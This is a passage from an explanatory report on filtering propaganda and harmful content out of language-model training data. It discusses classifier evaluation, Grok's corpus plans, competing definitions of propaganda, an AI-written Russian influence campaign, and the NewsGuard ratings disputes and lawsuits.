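A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1, and one with very low precision or recall has an F1 close to 0. The imaginary propaganda filter described earlier had 47% precision and 80% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.59. When only 10 documents in 1,000 are propaganda, the same filter's F1 falls to 0.14.

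Anthropic's scores therefore don't measure how accurate the classifiers are on a real corpus, where weapons text is rare. The test documents were also artificial, because the researchers had no labelled ones. They had a version of Claude answer questions from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, to produce the harmful documents, and generated the harmless ones from ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

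With real documents, however, the filter no longer reduced dangerous knowledge when the team added the large model as a second step after the small one. The trained model even did slightly better on WMDP. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that written rules don't fully capture what counts as harmful. A developer who tested a propaganda classifier only on invented propaganda could similarly misjudge how well it works on real documents.

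The small model worked better alone. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

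Labeling would again be the hard part of building a propaganda filter. A page that explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous whoever published it, but whether a president's speech is propaganda may depend on who republishes it and why. A state broadcaster may air the speech to persuade viewers, while a historian may quote it as evidence.

A propaganda filter would also be harder to test. WMDP questions have correct answers that experts can check. Some propaganda claims are plainly false and would be just as easy to check, but many political questions have no answer that all sides accept, so whoever wrote the answer key would have to decide which answer to count as correct.

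The same filtering technology can be used for alignment or censorship. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that alignment research could help censors, points out that classifiers can remove abstract ideas and viewpoints, while keyword and domain lists are better suited to removing specific facts or events. Developers who reuse a filtered public corpus may unknowingly pass on its omissions.

### Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's corpus

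In June 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*, he also asked users of his social network X to submit "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

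Rewriting would be harder to check than filtering. A filter leaves the remaining documents unchanged, so an outsider with the corpus can compare it with the public web and look for gaps. A rewritten document may still seem complete after a model has changed its claims. The criteria in Musk's announcement were also very broad, and he didn't explain who would decide what counted as an error.

In early July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok. Within days the chatbot praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated problems to its training material and its instructions. The July answers may have come from new instructions, which a company can change in minutes, rather than from a rewritten corpus. Scientific American reported that the answers came from a version before Grok 4, which xAI released that same week. Musk's stated intention to rewrite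 the corpus isn't evidence that xAI did so.

### What developers disclose

The best overview of what developers have disclosed is the survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier, which covers up to about the end of 2024. They sorted the filters into eight types, including toxicity classifiers, word lists and blocklists, and none is specifically for propaganda. They searched the reports for words such as "toxic", "bias" and "hate", but not for "propaganda" or "political", so they could have missed a political filter.

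The amount of detail varies widely. Google's Gemini report mentions removing harmful content "based on our policies" but does not specify what the filter removes. Meta's Llama 3 report describes detecting toxic text without deleting it, and using the information later in training. The survey found no description of a harm filter in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 or Mistral's Mixtral. These companies may have published more since.

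Filters without a political purpose can still remove a lot of text about people and public life. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on web pages that mention people by name. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the sentences examined, while two quality filters removed between 11% and 45%, depending on the filter and the group of people mentioned. A developer could therefore truthfully report having no propaganda filter even if its quality filter removes far more political text than Tilde's topic filter did.

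A company may filter its training data without describing the filter. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude was among those that didn't describe a harm filter, and two years later the company published its experiment with filtering out text about weapons. That post doesn't state whether Anthropic used the filter for the Claude models it sells.

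## Choosing a definition of propaganda

A developer who wants to remove propaganda first has to define it, and the definition determines which documents are removed. Tilde and Lapa both tried to remove propaganda, but Tilde's blocklists filter texts by publisher, while Lapa's classifier estimates whether a text is true. Tilde's blocklists would exclude a sober, accurate article from a sanctioned Russian broadcaster, but Lapa's classifier should accept it.

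The word "propaganda" comes from the name of a body of cardinals that Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622 to spread the Catholic faith. It was once neutral, but in English it became mainly an insult after the First World War. People who build a filter for training data could define propaganda by who is speaking, what they intend, which techniques they use, whether the content is false, whether it is coordinated, or how it affects people's reasoning.

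### Speaker and intent

Under the simplest rule, a text is propaganda if a state or political party controls its publisher. A developer can apply this rule with a list of domains, without reading the texts. It typically errs by removing a state broadcaster's football results along with its war coverage, and it also misses state text that private sites reprint.

The rule also needs to distinguish state control from state funding. The German government funds Deutsche Welle, which published *Fact check*, an explainer on how to spot propaganda. A filter that excluded every state-funded broadcaster would exclude this explainer.

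A classifier can contain a hidden speaker definition, one that identifies propaganda by who published it. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes QProp, a 2019 dataset of about 51,000 news articles. Its makers labelled about 5,700 of them as propaganda based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the websites they came from. A classifier trained on those labels receives only the text, but it learns how articles from certain outlets tend to read.

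Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell's textbook *Propaganda and Persuasion* (1986) defines propaganda mainly by intent, as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in ways that serve the propagandist's aims. Persuasion, in their account, tries to satisfy both the persuader and the audience.

The distinction makes sense, but a filter can't observe intent. A developer would have to infer it from the publisher, which brings back the speaker rule, or from leaked instructions, which are rarely available. The typical error is misreading a motive. For example, someone who sincerely believes a ministry's claims and repeats them on a blog isn't trying to manipulate anyone, though the post may match the ministry's text almost word for word.

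### Lists of techniques

In 1937 Clyde Miller, a professor at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis with money from Edward Filene, a department-store owner. That year it published a list of seven devices:

- Name-calling attaches a bad label to a person or idea.
- Glittering generalities attach a vague good word, such as "freedom".
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something people respect, such as a flag or a church.
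- Testimonial uses the opinion of someone the audience admires or hates.
- Plain folks presents the speaker as an ordinary person.
- Card stacking selects only the facts that help one side.
- Bandwagon claims that everyone else already agrees.

The Institute sent its bulletins to schools and applied the devices to American speakers as well as foreign ones. As war approached, Americans who wanted to help Britain complained that the Institute treated British and German propaganda as equivalent. In 1941 Martin Dies's congressional committee on subversives began investigating the Institute's supposed left-wing sympathies. The Institute was also losing funding.

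The Institute for Propaganda Analysis suspended its work in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its farewell bulletin explained that in wartime, people could easily misunderstand a dispassionate analysis of "good" and "bad" propaganda, and opponents of the war effort could misuse it. The Institute had published its method and applied it to all sides, but critics still called the Institute biased. An AI developer who publishes a definition of propaganda should expect the same accusation.

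Language-processing researchers revived the approach in 2019 with a list of 18 techniques, including loaded language, exaggeration and appeal to fear. Annotators mark the exact phrases that use each one. Later lists have 22 techniques for memes and 23 for news in several languages, according to *When Agents Persuade*.

A rule that identifies propaganda by its techniques typically errs by flagging ordinary politics. For *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), annotators applied a list of 25 techniques to parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and to Russian social media. They marked about 7,500 passages in 222 documents, or roughly 34 per document. The researchers chose heated topics, which raises the number, but arguing about such topics is part of the job of a member of parliament. The word "persuasion" in the corpus's title describes what such lists detect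 more accurately than "propaganda" does.

Some researchers still link the techniques to authoritarian governments. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) introduces propaganda as a tool that such governments particularly favour, although the standard dataset it uses consists of English-language news articles.

### Testing techniques on a real campaign

Techniques would be more useful for identifying propaganda if propagandists used them much more than ordinary journalists do. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested this on Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets and compared them with 2,385 articles on similar topics from the French press group that owns the newspaper *Ouest-France*.

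| Measure | Campaign | Press group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences with a quotation | 11% | 32% |
| Subjectivity score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Objectivity score | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | almost 10% | 2.5% |

A program called VAGO scored subjectivity and objectivity by counting opinion words, names and other factual details. The campaign scored lower on objectivity in 19 of 20 topics. Its articles were also more negative and, according to one of the sentiment models, became even more negative towards the end.

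The team then found the source of some of these differences. On 50 of the 84 sites, at least one article contained text left over from the AI model that wrote it. One article included a complete ten-point checklist, in which the model had checked off condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leadership, writing positively about Putin and removing all mention of other media.

That last instruction probably explains part of the shortage of quotations. The operator could fix the shortage by deleting one line from the prompt, and a filter trained on this campaign would then have less to detect.

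Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in more than purpose, since AI wrote the campaign's articles while people wrote the newspaper articles. A fairer test would add honest news rewritten by AI and opinion columns written by people.

A filter would have particular trouble with opinion columns. The same research group's *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) found that 78% of articles in an earlier propaganda collection read as opinion, but so did 55% of the mainstream articles. Sourcing distinguishes propaganda from mainstream news better. In a hand-checked sample from that collection, 35% of propaganda articles cited adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream ones.

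Suppose a set of 10,000 articles included 100 that were propaganda, and a filter removed every poorly sourced article. It would remove 65 of the propaganda articles and 1,980 acceptable ones, so only about 3% of the removed articles would be propaganda. Combining several measures should improve on that, but such measures still seem better suited to an investigator who already suspects a group of websites than to a filter that must classify billions of individual pages.

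### Falsity

*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* classifies propaganda as a type of fake news, whereas *When Agents Persuade* separates it from false claims that a fact-checker could refute. A definition based on falsity has the advantage that it can apply equally to every speaker, since people who disagree about a government can often agree on whether a bridge collapsed.

Much propaganda is true or makes no factual claim at all. *Fact check* defines propaganda by its selective presentation of information and gives examples from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. One was an animation in the style of *The Lego Movie* that showed off Iran's military power. Another cartoon, which made no claim a fact-checker could correct, showed a gigantic JD Vance, the US vice-president, rampaging through Tehran like Godzilla.

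The rule also catches honest mistakes, such as an early casualty figure that a newspaper later revised or health advice that was correct ten years ago. A developer who mainly wants to remove false claims could call the filter a falsehood filter and avoid the argument about propaganda.

### Coordination

Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because it can serve as a "political cudgel". They write that their own term, "state-coordinated media", broadly covers what scholars call propaganda. They apply it to documents that share long stretches of wording with text that a government scripted or selected. People with opposing views of the Chinese government could therefore run the same program and get the same count.

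The rule works only where researchers have found the scripts. It misses articles that editors write on their own initiative to please officials, and it flags critics who quote a script at length.

Coordinated text isn't necessarily deceptive. Parents benefit when every clinic publishes the same official vaccination schedule, so a developer would need a reason besides coordination to remove it from its training data.

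### Effect on reasoning

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that propaganda can be true and sincerely meant. He is most concerned with speech that appeals to an ideal while undermining it. In one of his examples, an American politician says that there are Muslims among us. The statement is true, but it works as a warning because it relies on a prejudice that the audience already holds and that evidence doesn't easily change.

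This account explains the harm better than the others do, but it is the hardest to turn into a filter. Someone has to decide which ideals matter and which of the audience's beliefs are flawed, and political opponents often disagree about both. The effect also depends on the reader and the context. The politician's sentence has a different effect in a campaign speech than in Stanley's book, but a classifier trained to flag it might remove both texts.

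### Propaganda in open societies

None of these definitions limits propaganda to dictatorships, and two well-known theories hold that open societies produce a great deal of it.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, in *Propaganda* (1962), distinguished propaganda that stirs people to revolt from a quieter kind that makes them fit in. Films, advertising and schools can spread a way of life without anyone planning the message. Ellul thought educated people were especially susceptible, because they take in the most second-hand information and feel obliged to have an opinion on everything. If he was right, a developer has no propaganda-free text to use as "good" examples for a classifier.

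In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that American news favours government and business even without a censor, because of five pressures: concentrated ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official sources, organized complaints and anticommunism. In one comparison, they counted 78 *New York Times* articles on a Polish priest murdered by the communist secret police and 57 on the killings of 100 religious workers in Latin American countries allied with the United States.

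One objection to Herman and Chomsky's explanation is that the Polish officers' trial kept giving reporters new events to cover. But even if the explanation is right, a filter that judges articles one at a time couldn't remove the bias they describe, because each of the 78 articles may be accurate and fair. The bias lies in which deaths the newspaper covered, so a developer could correct it only by adding text about the other deaths.

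### The word in law

A developer could look for a definition in the law, because some countries have legislated on propaganda. Since 1951, the United States has barred government agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" without authorization from Congress. The ban was a reaction to a federal official's speaking campaign for a national healthcare plan, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), a manual from the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress.

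Congress never defined either word, so GAO has done so case by case. It recognizes three kinds of banned material, which Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) illustrates with past decisions:

- Self-aggrandizement glorifies an agency or official.
- Covert propaganda conceals the agency's role as the source.
- Purely partisan material has no connection with official duties, or is designed to help a party or candidate.

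The covert category can include text that is entirely accurate. In *Department of Education* (2005), GAO examined a video that the department had bought for $38,421. It contained a ready-made television report about free tutoring, which ended with the words "I'm Karen Ryan reporting" and never named the department. The department replied that the report was purely factual, and the Justice Department had defended similar videos the same way. GAO rejected this defense because viewers who don't know the source can't judge how far to trust what they hear. Congress had already sided with GAO on this in May 2005.

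The ban came before the courts in October 2026, after the Department of Homeland Security spent $20 million on television ads that promoted President Trump before the midterm elections. CBS News' *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads* (2026) reports that the White House defended the ads as public service announcements. A New York judge halted the spending on 11 October, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in their claims, including a claimed breach of the propaganda restrictions (Hutzler, *Trump’s taxpayer-funded propaganda ads halted by federal judge*, 2026).

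On 28 October Judge Loren AliKhan in Washington reached a similar view in a lawsuit by the Democratic National Committee, according to Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*. A month later she declined to extend her order because the elections were over. She still thought the Democrats would probably win their claim that the spending was unlawful, according to Swenson and Bedayn (2026) of the Associated Press. Both judges' rulings were preliminary.

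The ads weren't covert. *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded Pro-Trump Ads* (Dixon, 2026) reports that they carried the notice "Paid for by the U.S. Government", and Trump later offered to pay for them himself. If he had paid from the start, the ban would not have applied to the same videos. The ban also covers only activity within the United States, so it doesn't restrict government broadcasts abroad. American law regulates how agencies spend money, which gives a filter little help in classifying a text.

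Russian law classifies texts as propaganda by their subject and attitude. A 2013 law banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at minors, and a December 2022 law extended the ban to all ages. A novel that treats a gay couple sympathetically can break it, even if no government coordinated the book and it makes no factual claims. Many other countries protect the same novel as free expression. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the 2013 law violated freedom of expression and was discriminatory.

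A publisher might therefore withdraw a sympathetic Russian-language article on the subject to comply with Russia's propaganda law, and if a copy survived in an archive, Tilde's propaganda filter could delete it along with everything else on the topic.

### Five documents under six definitions

The disagreement between the definitions is easier to see with particular documents. These five are invented:

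- An article by staff at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reports a grain deal accurately and in a flat tone.
- A Voice of America editorial condemns a foreign government in emotional language. Its facts are correct, and it states that it presents the views of the US government.
- A health ministry's vaccination leaflet gives accurate advice under the slogan "Don't let your child be next". Clinics copy it, with the ministry's logo, onto their websites.
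- A charity's campaign page tells the story of one hungry child to raise money. It includes an outdated statistic that is now wrong.
- A privately owned local paper prints a ministry's script about a new dam under a reporter's name. Every statement in it is true.

| Document | Speaker | Intent | Technique | Falsity | Coordination | Effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT article | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No | No |
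| Voice of America editorial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Vaccination leaflet | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Charity page | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Local paper | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The vaccination leaflet counts as propaganda under three definitions and the RT article under only one. A false or inflammatory RT article would meet more of the definitions, but the speaker rule gives the same result for every RT article. Only the charity's mistake counts as propaganda under the falsity rule.

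The intent behind three documents is unclear. The ministry wanted to influence the local paper's readers, but the editor may only have needed to fill a page. The leaflet tries to change what parents do, but Jowett and O'Donnell might call it persuasion, because parents benefit too.

Some of the other verdicts are debatable. A developer who limited the speaker rule to news organizations would keep the leaflet. A developer using Stanley's definition would keep the local paper's article if they thought the hidden byline was harmless.

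GAO's test for covert propaganda, if extended to all five, gives yet another result, because only the local paper hides who wrote the text. Hidden authorship may be the most defensible single reason to treat a document differently, since a model that learns from the article has no way to connect its claims with the ministry. Filtering by this test would also leave most of what people call propaganda in the corpus.

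### The objection about national myths

Researchers and developers tend to look for propaganda in other countries. A flyingpenguin blog post, *State media control influences LLMs. Just look at George Washington*, makes this complaint about Waight and colleagues' study. It argues that American textbooks, monuments and newspapers have repeated a flattering account of Washington for two centuries, so a model trained on English text absorbs that account just as a model trained on Chinese text absorbs the Communist Party's.

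The post points out that Washington signed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 and spent years trying to recapture Ona Judge, who had escaped slavery in his household. It claims that language models typically leave this out, but reports no systematic test.

The reply is that scripting and censorship can be measured, and China has far more of both. There is no collection of scripts for American newspapers' articles about Washington like the one for Chinese newspapers. The blog post itself relies on a 2015 *New York Times* article and published histories, which anyone can print and a crawler can archive. Chinese censors remove equivalent criticism of the party's leaders.

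Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a large amount of consistently worded text in a language that has little other training text and that few people use outside the country. Stories about Washington may be numerous and consistently worded, but English dominates most corpora, and people write in it all over the world.

This reply answers the claim that the two cases are identical. It doesn't answer Ellul, who thought a society could spread its myths without scripts. A filter that looks only for scripts would miss those myths. The reply also doesn't excuse researchers from measuring their own governments' propaganda. The Education Department's tutoring report was a government script, and in the 1980s the US Small Business Administration wrote editorials for newspapers to print as their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations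 and Propaganda* notes that no federal agency monitors the government's publicity. A developer could use the program that found the Chinese scripts to search its corpus for wording from American and European press releases.

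## Using lists of banned or low-rated sources

A developer who has settled on a definition of propaganda still has to apply it to billions of pages. A blocklist takes the least computing, almost none, because the filter doesn't have to process the text. The developer can also explain the result in one sentence, by saying that the model didn't learn from the listed sites.

A published list is easier to check than a classifier. A newspaper can look for its own name, and a critic can count the left-wing and right-wing outlets. But many ratings are commercial products, and a developer who licenses them may not be free to publish them.

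Most developers lack the staff to judge thousands of news sites, so they may buy or copy someone else's ratings. They still choose the rater and the cut-off, but they adopt the rater's definition of propaganda and any mistakes in the ratings. The rater may also have meant only to warn readers, who can still open an article from a low-rated site, whereas a blocklist built from the same ratings removes every page on that site from the training data.

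### How NewsGuard scores a website

NewsGuard, whose chatbot audit began the debate over the Pravda network, publishes its rating method in detail. Two media executives, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded the company in 2018. By February 2026 it had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria worth a total of 100 points.

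| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
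| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. It accepts that this makes some scores less precise, but considers partial credit impractical across thousands of sites. It calls any site scoring below 60 unreliable, and tells readers to use "maximum caution" with those below 40. Readers once saw only a green mark for scores of 60 or more and a red one for anything lower, according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*.

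Under these weights, a site that failed only the first two criteria, because it published many false stories and gathered news irresponsibly, would score exactly 60 and count as "Credible with Exceptions". A site with no false stories could score only 57 if it failed the second, third and fourth. A developer who mainly wants to remove false content would do better to use the result for the first criterion than the total score.

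Before publishing a rating, a NewsGuard analyst contacts any site that seems likely to fail a criterion. NewsGuard prints the publisher's comments with the rating and posts later complaints on its website. In 2019, it changed the *Daily Mail* website's rating from red to green after the publisher objected, and admitted that it had been wrong, Nieman Lab reported. The correction would not have affected a model trained before the change.

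### What AI companies buy

In February 2023, NewsGuard began offering AI companies its ratings and a machine-readable catalogue of false claims (NewsGuard, 2023). It later advertised ratings for more than 8,500 domains "of the kind used to train AI models" and named Microsoft as a customer.

It isn't publicly known whether any developer has used the ratings to filter a pretraining corpus. Anthropic and Microsoft denied training models on NewsGuard's data, according to *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, a June 2026 article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American publication. OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. Microsoft may have used the ratings only for retrieval, since NewsGuard's marketing mentions Microsoft's search chatbot.

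Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the paper that AI companies use only a product called FAILSafe and don't license ratings of American news sites, though he said they were welcome to license everything. His account of what they use is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement about Microsoft, unless Microsoft's licence had ended or covered something narrower.

NewsGuard's *FAILSafe for AI* describes a service that tracks influence operations by the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. A developer who filtered a corpus with it would catch propaganda from three US adversaries but leave in whatever the governments of Turkey, Saudi Arabia or the United States publish. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. It created FAILSafe in response to its own chatbot audit, and it now runs a news chatbot that answers only from sources it considers trustworthy.

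### China Daily and Newsmax

The Free Beacon objected mainly that NewsGuard gives 44.5 points to *China Daily*, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department, and only 20 to Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also gets 44.5. Two other conservative American outlets, *The Federalist* and One America News, get 17.5 and 22.5.

Almost the whole gap comes from the judgement that *China Daily* passes the 22-point criterion on false content and Newsmax fails it. If *China Daily* failed too, it would have 22.5 points.

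Skibinski replied that *China Daily* publishes misleading claims, but not often enough to fail. NewsGuard's label for the paper does mention its denials of human rights abuses against the Uyghurs. He said Newsmax had published "enough" false or misleading claims to fail. One example was an interview in which a consultant concluded from video that Renée Good had been accelerating towards the immigration agent who killed her in Minneapolis. This conclusion contradicted analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

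A low Newsmax score has some independent support. In 2025 a Delaware judge found that the network had broadcast false statements about Dominion, a maker of voting machines, and Newsmax later paid $67 million to settle the case. But those broadcasts dated from after the 2020 election, and the score covers Newsmax's website, not its television channel.

NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if there is clear evidence against it. Skibinski's more important concession was that, in the case of *China Daily*, China's control of information could keep such evidence from coming out. He defended the rule as better than guessing. That seems right for a warning label, which should rest on evidence, but the rule is a serious weakness in a propaganda filter because a government can raise its newspapers' scores by suppressing the facts that would contradict them. Gene Hamilton, who heads the conservative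 group America First Legal, suggested not rating Chinese outlets at all, but a developer would then need another way to decide how to treat them.

The effect of the gap depends on how the developer uses the scores. A filter with a cut-off of 60 removes both sites, while one with a cut-off of 40 keeps *China Daily* and removes Newsmax.

### Reliability and political lean

Critics also accuse NewsGuard of favouring the left in general. The Free Beacon counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who donated to Republicans. It also cited several studies in which left-leaning outlets scored higher on average.

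NewsGuard (2024) answered the same charge by listing conservative outlets it rates as credible, including Fox News, the *New York Post* and *National Review*. Fox News scored higher than the left-leaning MSNBC, and the conservative *Washington Examiner* outscored the *New York Times*. The *Times* had lost its perfect score that April, as Maher (2024) reported in *Newsguard downgrades credibility scores for New York Times*. The libertarian magazine *Reason* found little evidence that NewsGuard was systematically biased against conservatives.

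Neither the averages nor the exceptions show whether the raters are biased. Biased raters would produce a gap between left- and right-leaning outlets, but so would fair raters if the right-leaning outlets in the sample published more false stories. A better test would be to give raters articles without the outlet's name and check whether the gap persisted.

NewsGuard argues that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. That is fair, but its criterion on news and opinion is more open to political judgement. A site can fail it by choosing stories one-sidedly without disclosing its point of view, and to decide that, an analyst needs some idea of what a balanced selection would be. The Free Beacon lost 12.5 points for not disclosing that it is conservative. It lost another 7.5 over how it disclosed its ownership, three months after it had reported on the political leanings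 of NewsGuard's staff (Washington Free Beacon's *Self-Anointed Media Gatekeeper Lowers 'Free Beacon' Quality Rating After Critical News Coverage*). The Free Beacon therefore has a stake in the dispute.

The paper also found an apparent mistake in its NewsGuard label. NewsGuard had accused the paper of making a false claim about voter registration software, but the paper produced two web pages that supported its story. NewsGuard deleted the example without conceding an error.

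Some raters separate political lean from reliability. AllSides, an American company, places outlets on a scale from left to right and doesn't rate their accuracy. Media Bias/Fact Check, a small site that Dave Van Zandt started in 2015, gives separate ratings for political bias and factual reporting. A developer who used a lean rating to remove "extreme" outlets would discard a careful socialist or nationalist magazine and keep a careless centrist one.

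### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

Advertisers used NewsGuard's ratings long before AI companies showed interest, and its work for them brought NewsGuard into conflict with the US government. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed not to advertise with certain outlets. In May 2025 it demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its customers' names and its rating methods.

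Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, defended the demand in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that the agency had sent similar demands to 16 other organizations, including the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). He said it was looking for collusion between companies that used shared lists, not punishing NewsGuard for its opinions. He also argued that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published.

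NewsGuard considers the investigation a pretext. Before he became chairman, Ferguson had publicly accused the company of leading boycotts to censor conservative media. NewsGuard puts its share of the market for such advertising tools at less than 0.1%, which would make it an unlikely target for a competition case. It handed over more than 40,000 pages, and its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from that business.

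The FTC also restricted NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025 it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that the merged company not direct clients' spending based on publishers' political views or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" set by a third party. NewsGuard calls this a blacklist and says Newsmax lobbied for the wording. NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, relying partly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on government interference with private speech.

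In April 2026 three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted similar terms in a settlement with the FTC (2026) and several states. Agencies can still apply such standards when a client explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, telling the court the settlement had resolved its concerns about the company, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made the harm worse.

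Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it hadn't shown irreparable harm. Another judge in Washington had reached the opposite result for Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that received a similar demand (MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 the appeal judges also questioned its lawyer about the harm (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No ruling had been reported by early December, and no court has decided whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased.

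The case matters to developers because pressure on a rater can change what it rates. NewsGuard's lawyer told Judge Friedrich that the company had stopped reporting on misinformation in domestic advertising and now covered only foreign misinformation, according to Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. This contradicts Ferguson's statement that nothing had changed. If the lawyer was right, a developer who relied on that work would now lack some information about American sources.

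NewsGuard has critics on the left as well as the right. Consortium News, a left-wing site with a low rating, sued the company and the US government in 2023. It argued that NewsGuard, which had a Pentagon contract, was rating the site on the government's behalf. Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in March 2025. She found that Consortium News had not adequately alleged that the government controlled the ratings, and held that the disputed statements were "non-actionable expressions of opinion". A developer who uses NewsGuard's scores to filter training data treats those opinions as measurements.

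### Earlier lists

In November 2016 the *Washington Post* reported on PropOrNot, an anonymous group that had listed more than 200 websites as outlets for Russian propaganda. The list combined Russian state media with independent American sites, including Consortium News and the finance blog Naked Capitalism. PropOrNot judged sites by whether they echoed Russian messages, and didn't require evidence that anyone there did so knowingly. Two weeks later, after complaints, the *Post* added a note that it didn't vouch for the group's findings.

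The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British nonprofit, uses a broader standard than falsity. It looks for "adversarial narratives" that could cause harm, even if they consist of true statements. In December 2022 it reported on the disinformation risk of 69 American news sites. The ten it considered riskiest were all conservative or libertarian, and included *Reason* and the *New York Post*. NewsGuard rates the *New York Post* as credible, so a developer's choice of rater would determine whether a model learned from that paper.

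Wikipedia's volunteer editors debate sources in public and archive the arguments. They can "deprecate" a source, which means articles should generally not cite it. In 2017 they first did this to the *Daily Mail*, which NewsGuard later marked green. They have since deprecated RT, CGTN and Newsmax. In 2021 they narrowly decided against deprecating *China Daily*, partly because there were few other usable sources on China, but they still advise caution with it.

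The editors treated Newsmax more strictly than *China Daily* partly because an encyclopedia may need a weak source when no better one exists, a reason unrelated to reliability. A developer might make the same choice for subjects with little coverage, but would need to know the editors' reason, which a bare list of domains doesn't include.

### Whether raters agree

If independent raters reach similar results, one rater's politics probably don't explain all of them. Hause Lin, Jana Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of Media Bias/Fact Check, in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023). The sets generally correlated strongly, and the researchers combined them into scores for 11,520 domains.

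Raters whose scores correlate strongly rank sites in much the same order, but they can still disagree about which sites to remove. Suppose one rater gives four sites 30, 50, 70 and 90 points, and another gives them 10, 30, 50 and 70. The correlation is perfect, but removing every site below 60 would exclude two sites by the first rater's scores and three by the second's. Easy cases also raise the correlation, because almost every rater puts Reuters above a site that invents miracle cures. The disputes are about outlets in between.

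Agreement between raters doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate, because they may share an outlook or even data. The Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites, takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so agreement between those two adds no evidence of accuracy.

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine language models to rate news outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The models probably agreed partly because they had learned from similar text. All nine also favoured liberal outlets by default. If a developer asked one model to write a blocklist and a second to check it, their agreement would be little evidence that the list was accurate.

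Evidence from people with different politics is more persuasive. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) surveyed about 2,000 Americans on how much they trusted 60 sites. Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than highly partisan or fake news sites, though the gap was smaller among Republicans. With the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

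This suggests that expert ratings reflect more than the experts' own politics, at least for telling established news outlets from fabricated ones. It gives much less support for removing an outlet such as the *Daily Wire*, which NewsGuard scores at 49.5. The participants were also all American, and people can trust a familiar outlet without knowing how accurate it is.

### What a list misses

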